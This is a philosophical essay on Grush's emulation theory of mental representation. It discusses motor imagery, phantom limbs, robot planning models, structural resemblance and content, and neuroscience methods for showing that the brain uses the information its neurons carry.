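Motor imagery is imagining making a movement, including how it would feel. On Grush's theory, people do this by running an emulator of the body off-line. *Motor imagery as a cognitive mechanism in interventions for children* calls this one of the two leading theories of motor imagery. The other is the simulation theory associated with Marc Jeannerod, who described motor imagery as "a subliminal activation of the motor system". As Grush understands the simulation theory, activity in the brain's motor areas is enough for imagery, without an emulator.

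Much evidence fits both theories. People take about as long to imagine an action as to perform it. If they imagine moving a finger back and forth between two targets faster and faster, they reach their limit at about the same speed as when they actually move it. Many motor areas are active during imagery, though usually not the primary motor cortex, which is one of the last stages before the spinal cord.

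Grush's main argument against the simulation theory is that a motor plan differs from a feeling of movement. A plan specifies muscle tensions or joint angles, whereas motor imagery consists of mock sensations from muscles and joints. Only the body, or an emulator of it, can turn a plan into the sensations that carrying it out would produce. Grush compares the simulation theory to the idea that a pilot who moved her hands and feet in an empty room would see instrument readings. She would need a flight simulator to turn her movements into readings.

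Imagining turning a letter *d* and imagining turning a letter *b* may involve exactly the same command to the hand but produce different images, so the command alone can't determine the image. For Grush, the images differ because the emulator was in a different state when the command arrived.

Motor commands seem to matter for such images. In a 1998 experiment by Mark Wexler and colleagues, people mentally rotated shapes while twisting a handle. They did much better when the two rotations went in the same direction. Grush says that his theory predicts this, and that it would have counted against the theory if direction had made no difference.

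The argument shows that imagery requires more than a plan. But it doesn't show that the extra element is an articulated emulator, because a lookup table of remembered sensations could also turn plans into feelings. It also doesn't show that the same mechanism guides real movements. And Grush allows that some supporters of the simulation theory may mean much the same as he does.

### Phantom limbs

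Many people who have lost an arm still feel that it is there. Some can move this phantom arm at will, while others find it paralysed. Grush reports, based partly on a personal communication from the neurologist Vilayanur Ramachandran, that people with a paralysed phantom had commonly been unable to move the real arm for a time before the amputation, while those who can move their phantom had commonly lost the arm without such a period beforehand.

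An emulator that learns would explain the difference. While the real arm was paralysed, every command was followed by a signal that the arm hadn't moved, so the emulator gradually learned that commands have no effect. After a sudden amputation, there is no signal, so nothing causes the emulator to change. People with a paralysed phantom appear to know very well what they are trying and failing to do, whereas the simulation theory seems to imply that they cannot form the plan to move it. Grush adds that nobody feels that a chair is paralysed, although nobody can move one by willing it. On his view, a limb feels paralysed only if a person can make a plan for it and the expected feedback doesn't come.

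This is ingenious, but the evidence is thin. Grush concedes in a note that emulators do not seem to adapt this way in other cases of paralysis, and says he uses the example mainly to clarify the difference between the theories.

Later research also suggests that moving a phantom is not an off-line activity. In *New insights into muscle activity associated with phantom hand movements*, Chateaux, Rossel and colleagues (2024) recorded muscle activity in the upper arms of six people who had lost an arm above the elbow. When they moved their phantom hands, muscles in the stump contracted in patterns that depended on the movement, which does not normally happen in motor imagery. The researchers suggest that nerves that once served the hand may have grown into the remaining muscle. They also cite earlier work in which blocking sensation in the stump by cutting off its blood supply made the feeling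 of movement disappear, even though the muscles could still contract.

That finding is hard for Grush's account to explain. If an emulator alone produced the feeling of movement, blocking sensation should not remove it, because losing sensation gives the brain no evidence that nothing moved. It seems more likely that people feel a phantom limb move at least partly because real signals come back from the stump.

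*Phantom limb perception interferes with motor imagery after unilateral upper-limb amputation*, a 2016 study of people who had lost an arm, provides better support for something like an emulator. Participants had to rotate hands in their imagination. Those who felt no phantom during the task did as well as people with two arms, even many years after the amputation, so whatever they used to imagine a hand still worked after the hand was gone.

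### A robot that plans before it moves

Off-line use is easier to see in a machine, where we can inspect the parts. *MURPHY* (Mel, 1988) describes a robot, Murphy, with a camera pointed at its own arm, which could bend at the shoulder, elbow and wrist. The camera fed a grid of 64 by 64 visual units, and another 273 units stood for the angles of the three joints. Murphy spent about an hour moving its arm through about 4,000 of a billion possible positions, and learned how the arm looked in each. After that, activity in the joint units alone could produce a rough picture of the arm on the visual grid.

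Murphy could then search, without moving, for a way to reach a target. It changed the joint angles step by step in the model, compared the pictured hand's position with the target, and continued from the most promising position. When the pictured hand reached the target, Murphy moved its real arm there in a single step, without the false starts.

This clearly meets Grush's definition of representation, and the robot, Murphy, is his main example. Grush says that Murphy's emulator works only with patterns of pixels and has no part that corresponds to the elbow, but the robot in Mel's 1988 paper had units for the elbow's angle. The emulator was therefore partly articulated. It was also partly a lookup table, because each visual unit stored the combinations of angles that had activated it and filled in the gaps between them.

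Grush makes a useful distinction between emulating a picture and emulating what the picture shows. If a predator goes behind a rock, it disappears from the picture, but an animal's model of its surroundings can still have a state for the predator. Grush calls such models amodal, because they are not tied to vision or any other sense, and he thinks perception consists in keeping such a model up to date. Such a model would let people try out actions involving things they can't currently see. But the proposal goes well beyond the evidence from reaching, which concerns only a person's own body.

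Murphy shows that a physical system with no understanding of what it is doing can plan with a stand-in, but not that brains do so. Grush's theory requires a model that works both off-line and on-line. Murphy did only the off-line half, since it never used its model to improve what it got from the camera, and the people in Wolpert's experiment needed only the on-line half. Neither case shows that one circuit in the brain does both jobs.

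### Do people try out actions on an emulator?

An experiment by Johnson, which Grush discusses, gives one reason to think that people act on stand-ins. People's expectations about which grips on an object would be comfortable closely matched the grips that were. Johnson concluded that people imagine the movement and use the result to choose a grip. If so, they are using the imagined movement as a stand-in for the real one, as the definition of a representation requires. But they may simply remember which grips have been comfortable before.

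Recent work shows that imagined movements can affect real ones. In *Motor imagery enhances performance beyond the imagined action* (Gippert, Shih and colleagues, 2025), 60 people reached for a target while a robotic device pushed their arms to one side. The direction of the push varied from trial to trial. People normally can't adapt to this, but they can if each direction follows a different preparatory movement, even if they don't notice the connection. One group made the preparatory movement, another only imagined making it, and a third did neither, though all three saw a cue showing which way the push would go.

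The people who moved adapted best, but those who only imagined moving also adapted, and the third group hardly did. When the pushes stopped, the imagery group's reaches veered in the opposite direction. This shows that they had learned to counteract particular pushes rather than just stiffen their arms.

Imagining a movement therefore had an effect that seeing the cue did not. However, the imagery may have worked because it involved planning a particular movement. Parrell and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which planning alone kept two conflicting motor memories apart. If planning also produced this result, the simulation theory explains it as well as Grush's does. Participants did not have to imagine the outcome of a movement and use it to choose what to do.

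Brain imaging complicates this account. *Greater neural overlap between motor imagery and working memory* (Van Caenegem, Moreno-Verdú and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of 697 papers. Working memory, which holds and manipulates information, overlapped with 60% of the brain volume involved in motor imagery, while real movement overlapped with 28%. Much of this difference arose because the working-memory network was larger. When the researchers matched the networks for size, the figures were 36% and 32%.

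This counts against the idea that imagining a movement is the same process as making it, with only the movement itself left out. So do experiments in which mental arithmetic slowed people's imagined movements but not their real ones. Grush can accept both results, because off-line use needs memory to store the starting position and executive processes to choose what to try. But his theory is then compatible with a wide range of results about timing and brain areas, so none of them supports it very strongly.

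Van Caenegem and colleagues also describe recordings from the primary motor cortex during imagined and real wrist movements. Some of the activity was common to both, some occurred only in real movements and some only in imagined ones. The imagery-only activity changed over time much as activity does in real movements, but in a form that did not drive the muscles. If this finding holds up, Grush was probably wrong to suggest that the signal to the body splits off before it reaches the primary motor cortex. But the finding may show how a brain can suppress a command while still processing it.

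Grush wrote in 2004 that motor control was the only field in which researchers had thoroughly tested his framework and largely confirmed it. The evidence is still much stronger for prediction during movement than for off-line use. Better evidence for off-line use would come from an experiment that kept the planned movement the same and changed only what people had learned to expect from it. For example, people could practise with a handle that moved a cursor either a short or a long way for the same push, and then choose between pushes they had never tried. The result would be hard to explain without a stand-in if their choices followed the new expectations and if interfering with the predicted outcome, while leaving the plan intact, changed those choices.

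## What makes a model about one target and not another?

An emulator that imitates a woman's arm well would imitate her identical twin's arm about as well, so something other than accurate imitation must make it a model of her own arm. An informational theorist could say that it models her arm because signals from that arm cause its states. Grush denies that causation, laws or information make something a representation, so he has to find the link between the emulator and its target in how a system uses the emulator. In his slides *Representation 1*, Bechtel calls this the "only strategy available" to Grush and asks how the user establishes that link.

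### Does "used to stand for" assume what it should explain?

Grush answered a version of this question in his 2004 reply to commentators. He wrote that something is a representation if and only if a system uses it to stand for something else, and that this use explains why it stands for that thing. The brain's motor areas use an emulator to represent the body by sending the emulator the same kinds of commands that they send to the body. An orange sticker on the right button of an answering machine helps the machine's owner only because it is easy to see. The sticker doesn't take the place of anything, so it isn't a representation in Grush's sense.

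Grush's use-based account would be circular if the controller had to interpret the emulator's states as being about the arm. Grush replies that the controller doesn't interpret anything. He says we can understand use without norms, "in terms of dynamical coupling or whatever", which leaves the details open.

Grush's circuit suggests a way to fill them in. A part *M* of a system stands in for a target *T* if:

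1. A controller sends commands that change *T*, and feedback from *T* affects its later commands.
2. The controller can send the same commands to *M*.
3. *M*'s output can enter the controller where the feedback from *T* would have entered, and affect later commands in the same way.

These conditions contain no semantic words and require no interpreter. They pick out the right twin, because the woman's brain sends no commands to her sister's arm, and they also allow a model to be wrong about its target. Suppose the woman's arm has weakened since the emulator last adjusted to it. By the three conditions, the emulator is about her arm as it is now, but is inaccurate. If a model were about whatever it fitted best, the emulator would be an accurate model of her arm as it was before it weakened.

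It is less clear which part of the circuit the emulator represents. The emulator replaces everything between the outgoing command and the returning signal, including nerves, muscles, an elbow and sensors, so it might represent only the signal. One answer is that, in Grush's design, one part of the emulator estimates the state of the arm and a separate step turns that estimate into a mock sensory signal. The estimate of the elbow's angle doesn't replace the signal, since the circuit still has to derive the signal from it.

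Mark Wexler, one of the commentators, gives a reason to expect the same in vision. When someone facing a cube moves sideways, its image on her retina changes shape as well as position. How it changes depends on the cube's three-dimensional shape, but objects with different shapes could have produced the same first image, so that image and the command to move don't determine the next one. To predict the next image reliably, a model needs states for the shape of the cube, not just for patterns of light. This helps explain why a state means *dog* and not *retinal image of a dog*, which was a serious problem for several informational theories.

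Another commentator, Barbara Webb, raises the opposite worry that something can have the right place in a circuit but be too simple to be a model. When a locust makes a rapid movement that shifts its view, a plain inhibitory signal from motor areas to sensory areas damps its visual response. Webb says this signal arguably fits Grush's diagram of an emulator, but it seems unwarranted to credit the locust with an internal model. She asks what would have to be added, such as matching the size or timing of the expected sensation, or being able to run off-line for planning. A signal with only one state could be right or wrong about very little, so a stand-in seems to need some structure as well as a place in the circuit.

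### Correspondence is cheap

Grush's 2001 chapter combines structure with use. According to *On Facing up to the Semantic Challenge*, in e-semantics the variables of an internal system correspond to variables in the environment, and the brain uses the internal system in place of the environmental one. Grush called mere correspondence with an algorithm a-semantics. An articulated emulator, with a part for each important variable of the arm, would fit the description of e-semantics.

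In *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, Gładziejewski (2015) borrows a definition of correspondence from Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie. A vehicle structurally resembles a target if one can pair at least some of its parts with parts of the target, and some of its relations with relations in the target, so that whenever one of these relations holds between parts of the vehicle, its partner holds between the corresponding parts of the target. The match can be partial, so a map can leave out most of a town and still structurally resemble it.

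By this definition, nearly everything resembles many other things. Four mugs ordered from coolest to hottest match four planets ordered from nearest to farthest from the sun, with "hotter than" corresponding to "farther than". There are 24 ways to pair four mugs with four planets. If any set of ordered pairs counts as a relation, all 24 preserve the structure, because one can define a relation that holds between two planets exactly when the first planet's mug is hotter than the second's. Allowing only natural relations would help, but not enough, because many things have some natural order. Morgan remarks that a map of the New York subway might also match the connections among some neurons in your brain.

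William Ramsey suggested that what a scientist wants to explain determines which of the things a model matches is its target. On this view, a rat's inner map represents its surroundings, rather than some stars in Andromeda, because the theory is about how rats find their way. Morgan objects that rats' maps would then have had no definite content until somebody studied rats. The objection seems decisive, at least for anyone who wants to explain the rat's behaviour by what its map represents.

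How a model is used is a better guide to its target. Gładziejewski discusses a toy car, originally Robert Cummins's example, that has to follow an S-shaped track. Inside the car, a rudder runs along an S-shaped groove and turns the wheels. The groove has the same shape as the track, but also as a printed letter and perhaps a bend in some river. If you change the track but not the groove, the car hits a wall, whereas changing the river has no effect on the car. Gładziejewski says that structural similarities are easy to find but that ones a mechanism exploits are harder to come by, and experiments can show which similarity the mechanism's success depends on.

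A key's success also depends on matching a lock, though nobody would say that the key represents the lock. Partly for this reason, Gładziejewski proposes four conditions:

- **Structural resemblance:** the vehicle works properly only if it resembles the target in structure.
- **Action guidance:** another part of the mechanism uses the vehicle to adapt what the system does to the target.
- **Decouplability:** the vehicle can do this without a causal connection to the target.
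- **Error detection:** the mechanism can detect that the vehicle doesn't match.

Gładziejewski thinks that anything that meets all four conditions is a representation, but doesn't claim that every representation must meet them. Decoupling can be weak or strong. It is weak in the toy car because the car as a whole must be on the track, even though neither the groove nor the steering wheel has contact with it. Decoupling would be strong if the car carried a miniature of itself and tried out several grooves on a miniature track before setting off. Strong decoupling is very close to Grush's original definition, and Gładziejewski argues that Grush's emulators meet all four conditions.

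If somebody puts the car on a track with a different bend, the car crashes. Gładziejewski distinguishes the track the car is on from the track it would have to be on for the groove to guide it successfully. Cummins called the first the target, and the second gives the content. The groove's content is quite general, because the groove could guide the car on any track of that shape. Its use on a particular occasion determines which track it represents correctly or incorrectly.

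This division of labour handles some of the cases that were problems for informational theories. Before chemists could distinguish jadeite from nephrite, people carved and traded both in the same ways, so a model that guided this work would be about what the two minerals have in common, which is plausibly *jade*. If a predator's model leads it to expect a sting from an insect, the model is right if the insect is a honeybee and wrong if it is a harmless dronefly, however many droneflies the predator has met. But use can't distinguish between targets that would respond in the same way to anything the user might do. Nobody can chase a rabbit without chasing an undetached part of one, so *rabbit* and *undetached rabbit part* remain as hard to separate as they were for Dretske.

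### Does it matter how the emulator works?

Grush wrote that, for the purpose of fast feedback, it doesn't matter how an emulator produces its output. Francisco Calvo Garzón replied in his commentary that how it does so determines whether Grush has a theory of representation or only of "applied forces". The states of a moving arm change continuously, but mental states may not. For example, activity that stands for one location can die away while activity for another rises, without the activity passing through the locations in between.

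Calvo Garzón argues that such jumps pose a dilemma for Grush. If Grush ignores them, he may have to give up emulators whose parts correspond to parts of the target and fall back on lookup tables, which are implausible in brains. If he explains them with the mathematics of dynamic fields, in which peaks of activity form and collapse, then "representation" may mean no more than that the brain turns sensory input into neural output. Grush answers that the dilemma arises only if all emulators must work alike. The brain may have many emulators that differ in whether they are continuous and whether their parts correspond to parts of the target.

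That resolves the dilemma about jumps but not the worry about applied forces. The three conditions above help with that worry. Emulators with and without matching parts both meet them, but only one with matching parts could be right about the elbow and wrong about the wrist. How an emulator works may therefore affect how much it represents more than whether it represents at all.

### The colour brown

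Otto Lappi's argument about brown, in *On Facing up to the Semantic Challenge*, is also an objection to e-semantics. Lappi argues that you could not use exact measurements of the light from some brown things to work out which other things are brown. If brown things don't form a physical kind, the environment may not contain the variable that the brain's variable is supposed to match. If many concepts are like brown, a theory on which the brain copies physical structure leaves out what the organism contributes.

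Lappi recommends c-semantics, his term for the view that content depends on both the environment and the organism, but he does not give a full account of such content. Grush can accept the point about brown without giving up correspondence. For example, whether a cup is within reach depends on the length of a person's arm as well as the cup's position, but it is still a fact about the world, and an emulator can misrepresent it.

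Control engineering has a place for the organism's contribution, because the plant, as Grush uses the term, includes the sensors. If someone imagines how a brown sofa would look by the window, her emulator takes the place of a loop that runs through the sofa, the light and her own eyes. The emulator's states could correspond to a variable that exists only in that whole arrangement. Lappi's objection does refute a version of e-semantics that admits only the categories of physics. But dropping that restriction allows many more variables, and therefore many more correspondences that use has to narrow down.

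### Wrong, or merely different?

A woman's emulator predicts that her hand is in one place when it is actually in another. In their commentary on Grush, Georgi Stojanov and Mark Bickhard ask what makes the emulator false. They say that Grush starts with engineering and later uses words like "expectation" and "representation", which apply only to things that can be true or false. An outside observer could judge the emulator false, but then somebody would have to explain the observer's representations.

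Stojanov and Bickhard also reject the appeal to evolution. On Millikan's theory, a lion that formed by chance, as Swampman did, would have organs with no functions, even if it were identical to a lion in a zoo. They conclude that having a function in her sense makes no causal difference. They prefer to start from anticipations, because an organism can find out for itself that what it anticipated has not happened.

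Grush agrees with them about observers and about evolution. He writes that if he turned out to have been built in a laboratory, he would still represent his surroundings because of what is going on in his brain now. But his main reply, that use involves no norms, answers the worry about a regress of interpreters better than the question about truth. If use is only coupling, a mismatch between emulator and hand seems to be merely a difference rather than an error.

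Suppose a hand is at 13, the goal is 17 and the emulator's estimate is 12. The circuit itself reduces the gap between hand and goal by moving the hand, and the gap between estimate and hand by changing the estimate. So, in a causal sense, the estimate has to fit the hand and the hand has to fit the goal.

This account is incomplete, because the circuit also makes bad corrections. If the hand is really at 12 and a noisy sensor reads 13, the correction moves a perfect estimate away from the truth. The standard must be the hand's real position, regardless of what the circuit does. Presumably that is the standard because reaches tend to miss when the estimate differs from it. What counts as error then depends on what counts as success. Gładziejewski follows Bickhard in tying success to keeping an organism far from thermodynamic equilibrium, which roughly means keeping it alive. That suits reaching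 for food, but it is harder to see how it would explain why an extra pawn on a chess player's trial board is an error, unless her goal of winning already has content of its own.

Gładziejewski's condition of error detection doesn't remove the difficulty. He says the toy car could meet it either with sensors that count how often it bounces off the walls or by comparing the feedback it predicted with the feedback it gets. But a mismatch shows only that something has gone wrong. As Thomas Campbell and John Pettigrew point out in another commentary, a difference between predicted and actual sensation could mean that the world has changed or that the emulator is out of date. A model can also be wrong without anyone noticing. The chess player's trial board, with one pawn too many, is still wrong even if the player wins and never looks at it again.

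### Are detectors models too?

Grush's theory needs a difference between a model and a detector, and Morgan argues that structure doesn't provide one. A tree 10 metres high on level ground casts a shadow about 17 metres long when the sun is 30° above the horizon, and about 6 metres long when it is at 60°. Shadows are shorter when the sun is higher throughout the day, so someone could use the shadow to tell the time. The shadow would then be a detector, because the sun causes its length, and also a structural model, because relations among its lengths match relations among the sun's positions. The same is true of the bending strip in a thermostat and the neurons that fruit flies use to avoid heat.

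Morgan tests this against the psychologist C. Randy Gallistel's account of structural representation, which he considers the best. It requires that the vehicle correspond in structure to the target, that the target's influence on the vehicle maintain the correspondence, and that the vehicle guide behaviour towards the target. A detector whose response varies by degrees can meet all three requirements. Morgan concludes that structural representations occur even in plants and are not distinctively mental. He thinks they seem special because people confuse them with the mental models involved in memory and imagination, which work when the target is absent.

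His conclusion helps Grush in one way, since it leaves off-line use to explain what structure can't. But plants also show that disconnection isn't enough. Many plants have an internal clock that keeps running for days in constant darkness and prepares them for dawn. The clock's states correspond to times of day and guide what the plant does, even without sunlight. Light also resets the clock when it drifts, so the plant comes close to meeting all four of Gładziejewski's conditions, at least if weak decoupling is enough. But the plant never runs the clock forwards to find out what would happen if it opened its leaves at midnight. If Grush wants to exclude plants, he needs to require that a system use its model to try out actions, as he did in 1997, and not only that the model can work while disconnected.

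### Does information come back in?

Emulators learn from feedback, so information from the target helps to shape them. Grush accepts this in his reply to Terry Dartnall, where he says that brains typically build and maintain emulators by observing real interaction, and that an emulator's ability to represent its target depends "in some strong sense" on the target itself. This is in tension with his claim that only the brain's current activity matters.

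One can reconcile the two by saying that past feedback explains why an emulator is accurate, while its present place in a circuit determines what it is accurate about. Suppose a surgeon takes an emulator that has learned from a patient's left arm and connects it to the circuit that controls her right. It seems better to call it a poor model of the right arm than a correct model of the left, as its history would imply, because that explains why her right hand keeps missing the cup she reaches for. By the same reasoning, Swampman would have an emulator of his own arm from the moment he came into existence.

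A stand-in also carries information while it is disconnected from its target. *Quantifying information in structural representations* (Mann, 2024) shows how to measure this information. Suppose the letters A to H name eight people, and the sign "AB" means A is taller than B. If the 56 possible signs are equally likely, each carries log₂ 56, or about 5.8, bits. Someone who learns which two letters a sign contains, but not their order, gets log₂ 28, or about 4.8, bits. The order supplies the remaining bit, so a relation between two letters carries one bit about a relation between two people, and neither person has to be present when the sign occurs. Similarly, an old map of India can carry information about where its cities used to be.

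Mann's result counts against the idea that information belongs only to detectors. But it doesn't show that information links a model to its target, because the calculation starts from probabilities that already connect the letters with eight particular people. If another eight people in the next town had the same order of heights, the same signs would fit them equally well. Mann also treats the amount of information as relative to what an observer already knows. And 56 unrelated symbols could carry the same 5.8 bits, so the amount of information doesn't explain what is useful about structure. One informal explanation is that adding a town to a map of ten others fixes its distances to all of them at once, while a list of distances would need ten new entries. Mann finds that formal work on computational complexity doesn't yet support such explanations.

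Information, or at least causation, more plausibly determines what a model is about when its user can't act on the target. Another commentator, Scott Jordan, proposed replacing representation with the idea that nervous systems "resonate" with regularities around them. Grush objected that he can think about the Eiffel Tower and the Big Bang without resonating with either. But he can't send commands to the Big Bang, so an emulator in his head can't substitute for it in a control circuit. His examples are therefore as much a problem for a purely causal reading of "use" as for Jordan's proposal.

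Bechtel's proposal that representations are presentations taken off-line can help here, because an earlier causal connection could determine what a state is about. The proposal works well for a person who remembers a dog that died years ago. She can no longer put her memory into a circuit with that dog, and the memory may fit the dog's litter-mate just as well, but it is a memory of her own dog because that was the dog she knew.

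It is harder to explain what a model is about when the system using it has never encountered the target. Maja Mataric's robot Toto wandered around a laboratory and recorded features such as corridors and walls so that it could find its way back to places it had been. Lynn Andrea Stein extended it into MetaToto, which could also go to places it had only been told about. MetaToto temporarily disconnected the last layer of its sensing and movement, ran through imaginary readings based on a description, and stored the same kind of memories as if it had been there. Once the robot sets off, those memories stand in for whatever building it is in, and it will get lost if that is the wrong building. Before then, only the description connects the memories with one building rather than another with the same plan. That connection depends on the person who supplied the description, whose own thoughts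 about the building still need explaining.

In both cases, the target is whatever actually caused the state or photograph, and a reliable correlation could not single it out. The dead dog and its litter-mate might have caused the same states equally reliably, just as Stampe's camera would have produced the same photograph of Judy or of Trudy. Grush can accept this kind of causal link as part of the answer to the content question and still hold that use makes something a representation in the first place.

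## How can researchers tell information that is present from information that is used?

If Grush is right that use makes something a representation, then anyone looking for representations in a brain has to find out what the brain uses. Most methods in neuroscience are better at finding information than at showing that the brain uses it. For example, a researcher can scan someone's brain while they look at pictures of faces and houses, and train a computer program to tell from the brain activity which kind of picture they are seeing. If the program succeeds, the activity carries information about faces, but perhaps no other part of the brain responds to it.

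### What a decoder can show

The researcher fits such a program, called a decoder, to some of the trials and tests it on the rest. If half the pictures are of faces, guessing would be right half the time, so a decoder that reliably does better shows that the activity carries some information about whether a picture shows a face.

A decoder's failure shows much less than its success. Suppose a neuron fires quickly for unripe and overripe apples, and slowly for ripe ones. Its firing rate carries a good deal of information about ripeness, but a straight line fitted to the data would be flat, so a decoder that detects only linear relations would find nothing. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, point out that a decoder's performance gives only a lower bound on the information in the activity. It is also risky to conclude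 that an area carries more information about one feature than another, because the decoder may have missed more of the information about the second.

A more powerful decoder creates a different problem. Information cannot increase along a causal chain, so the retina carries at least as much information about whether a visible animal is a dog as any later stage of vision that depends on it. A powerful enough decoder could in principle read *dog* from the retina. The later stages put the information in a format that makes the answer easier to extract.

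Researchers therefore often restrict themselves to linear decoders, which weight each neuron's activity, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold. A single neuron could do roughly the same, so a linear decoder is a crude model of a reader inside the brain. However, the observer chooses this constraint. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) note that the constraint may be too strict, since single neurons can do more than add, or too lenient, since a real neuron receives signals from only some of the cells that the decoder combines.

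Neurons may carry information that later stages of processing do not use, even when that information is easy to read from their activity. Cicmil and Krug (2015), in *Playing the electric light orchestra*, show this with an example from depth perception. The visual system judges depth partly from small differences in position between the two eyes' images. When experimenters reverse light and dark in one of the images, some neurons in the visual cortex still respond consistently to the difference in position, but the viewer gets no coherent impression of depth from it.

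### The colour of a ripe apple

Pohl and colleagues propose four measures that together describe the evidence for a representation. In their main example, researchers show someone apples, record her brain activity and note whether she chooses to eat each one. They want to know whether some neural response represents ripeness. The symbols are:

- *s*: the feature of interest, here ripeness
- *n*: any other feature, such as colour
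- *r*: the neural response
- *b*: the behaviour, here eating the apple or leaving it

As before, *H* is entropy, *I* is mutual information, and a vertical bar means "given". The first three measures each run from 0 to 1:

- **Sensitivity** is *I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*s*), the share of the uncertainty about ripeness that the response removes.
- **Specificity** is *I*(*s*; *r*) / *H*(*r*), the share of the response's variability that ripeness explains.
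- **Invariance** is 1 − *I*(*n*; *r* | *s*) / *H*(*r* | *s*). The bottom of the fraction is the variability left in the response once ripeness is fixed, and the top is the part of it that colour explains.

The remaining measure, **functionality**, is the response's causal role in later processing and in *b*. It has no formula of this kind, because information only measures statistical dependence.

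Sensitivity and specificity can differ greatly. If apples come in eight equally common grades of ripeness and the brain's response only separates the top four from the bottom four, its specificity is 1 but its sensitivity is ⅓. If there are only two equally common grades, and the brain responds to each with a pattern chosen at random from a separate set of four, the sensitivity is 1 and the specificity is ⅓.

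To see why invariance matters, suppose half the apples are red, and 90% of the red ones but only 10% of the green ones are ripe. One neural response occurs whenever the apple is red, whether or not it is ripe. Another matches ripeness 90% of the time, for red and green apples alike.

| | Response to colour | Response to ripeness |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to ripeness | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Specificity to ripeness | 0.53 | 0.53 |
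| Invariance to colour | 0 | 1 |
| Sensitivity to ripeness with colour held fixed | 0 | 0.45 |

A researcher who leaves colour out of the analysis sees only the first two rows and cannot tell the responses apart. If she includes colour, she finds that the first response carries no information about which red apples are ripe. Better still, she could use a variety of apple that is often green when ripe. If colour and ripeness were unrelated in her sample, the first response's sensitivity to ripeness would fall to 0, while the second's would stay at 0.53.

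This is a practical way to narrow down what a response carries information about, but it works only for features that can vary independently. For example, it cannot separate *rabbit* from *undetached rabbit part*. Once the presence of a rabbit is fixed, the presence of the part cannot vary, so the part explains none of the remaining variability and the response counts as perfectly invariant to it. The same is true with the two features swapped. The measures also cover only the features that somebody thought to include, as Pohl and colleagues stress.

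Invariance can be hard to establish in practice. Neurons in the parietal cortex respond to the number of items in a display. Several studies found that they do so whatever the items look like, but others found that the response also depends on the items' size. The neurons may carry a mixture of information about number and size, or they may respond specifically to number only when the task requires it.

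None of these three measures shows that information is used. Pohl and colleagues imagine that activity from the response to ripeness spills over into a neighbouring area that plays no part in the decision. Activity there would carry information about ripeness and predict whether the person eats the apple, because the response to ripeness affects both that activity and whether the person eats. To find out whether a response matters, researchers ideally need to change it and see what else changes.

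### Usable information and used information

Baker and colleagues, a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sort concepts of representation by how much they demand.

The least demanding concept of representation requires only that one thing carry information about another, so a person's heart rate represents how excited she is. This concept leaves no room for error. When someone first puts on prism glasses that reverse left and right, she reaches to the left for things that are on the right. But her visual system carries as much information about where things are as before, so a measure of information would not reveal the error.

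A more demanding concept requires the information to be usable, which means that it must bear on the system's goals and be in a format that some later process could read. The texture of a maze's walls is useless to a rat looking for the way through, but useful if the rat tries to climb out. This concept allows for error. People often see faces in electrical outlets, and if an area of the brain has the task of identifying people, its response to an outlet is a mistake rather than a correct signal of *face or outlet*. But whether the response counts as a mistake depends on which task the researcher assigns to the area, and Baker and colleagues admit that this approach cannot settle disagreements about tasks.

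The third concept requires the system to use the information, meaning that the state affects later processing or behaviour. When a person judges the overall direction of a cloud of moving dots, many of her neurons may carry information about the directions of individual dots, but perhaps only some of them affect her judgement. If someone reaches for an object and her hand closes on empty air, the misrepresentation is whichever state made her act as if something were there. The brain can also misuse intact information, which is why the reach fails with the prism glasses.

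Baker and colleagues do not rank these concepts, because each suits different research. A definition that requires actual use, for instance, excludes a foreign phrase that somebody has memorised but cannot yet understand, even though the memory may help her learn the language. In an informal poll they held at a 2024 conference, some researchers said they thought of representations in terms of use but published work about usable information, and nobody reported the opposite.

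Baker and colleagues define the user of a representation as the process that it feeds into and that performs the task. This definition avoids any appeal to intentions, as Grush's account must also do, but it is much broader than his. The angle of the arms on Watt's governor would count as used information, but for Grush it is at most a presentation, so he requires more than downstream use for representation.

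Grush's demand is also not just a stricter version of the others, because a chess player's trial board need not carry current information about the game. Pohl and colleagues set such cases aside, noting that imagining and hypothetical reasoning can occur independently of the state of the world. One could extend their measure of sensitivity to these cases by letting *s* be where a person's hand *would* be if she made the movement she is imagining. A good emulator would then score highly. But the researcher would need to know which movement she was imagining, which is difficult to discover when she doesn't move.

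### Changing a monkey's mind about motion

One of the best-known demonstrations that the brain uses information it carries concerns MT, an area of the visual cortex in which more than 90% of neurons prefer a particular direction of motion. A neuron fires fastest when something moves in its preferred direction through its part of the visual field, and neighbouring neurons mostly share a preference. In *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) tested whether monkeys use the information these neurons carry.

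The researchers trained rhesus monkeys to watch a patch of dots for one or two seconds while looking at a fixed point. On each trial, some of the dots moved together in one of two opposite directions and the rest moved at random. Two lights then came on, and the monkey reported the direction by looking at one of them. It got a drink if it was right. They made the task harder by reducing the percentage of dots that moved together.

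First, they showed that the information was present. They used recordings of 60 neurons to calculate how well an observer could do the task by comparing one neuron's activity with that of an imaginary partner that preferred the opposite direction. For one typical neuron, the observer would have needed 4.4% of the dots to move together to be right 82% of the time, while the monkey needed 6.1%. The two figures were within a factor of two of each other for 76% of the neurons. This suggests that the monkeys did not use all the information available, since combining many neurons should give better results than relying on one, unless the neurons share the same noise.

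The researchers also destroyed two or three square millimetres of MT with a toxin. To judge the direction of motion in the affected half of the visual field, the monkey then needed three to eight times as many dots to move together, but it could judge the orientation of stationary stripes as well as before. So MT contributes to judging motion. However, the damage might have affected performance only because MT normally keeps another area active, and that area supplies the information about direction.

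Electrical stimulation provided a better test. On a random half of the trials, the researchers passed a current of 10 microamps, in 200 pulses a second, through an electrode in MT for as long as the dots were visible. The current was so weak that it directly activated only neurons within about 0.085 millimetres of the electrode, most of which would prefer the same direction. If the monkey's brain uses their firing as a sign of motion in that direction, the current should make the monkey report that direction more often.

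They tried this at 62 places in three monkeys and found a statistically significant effect at 30. At 29 of those 30, the current pushed the monkey's choices towards the direction the neurons preferred. If the current had been equally likely to push choices either way, a result at least this one-sided would occur about once in 35 million attempts. In one experiment, the current had the same effect as making another 7.7% of the dots move in the preferred direction, and in another experiment, 20.1%.

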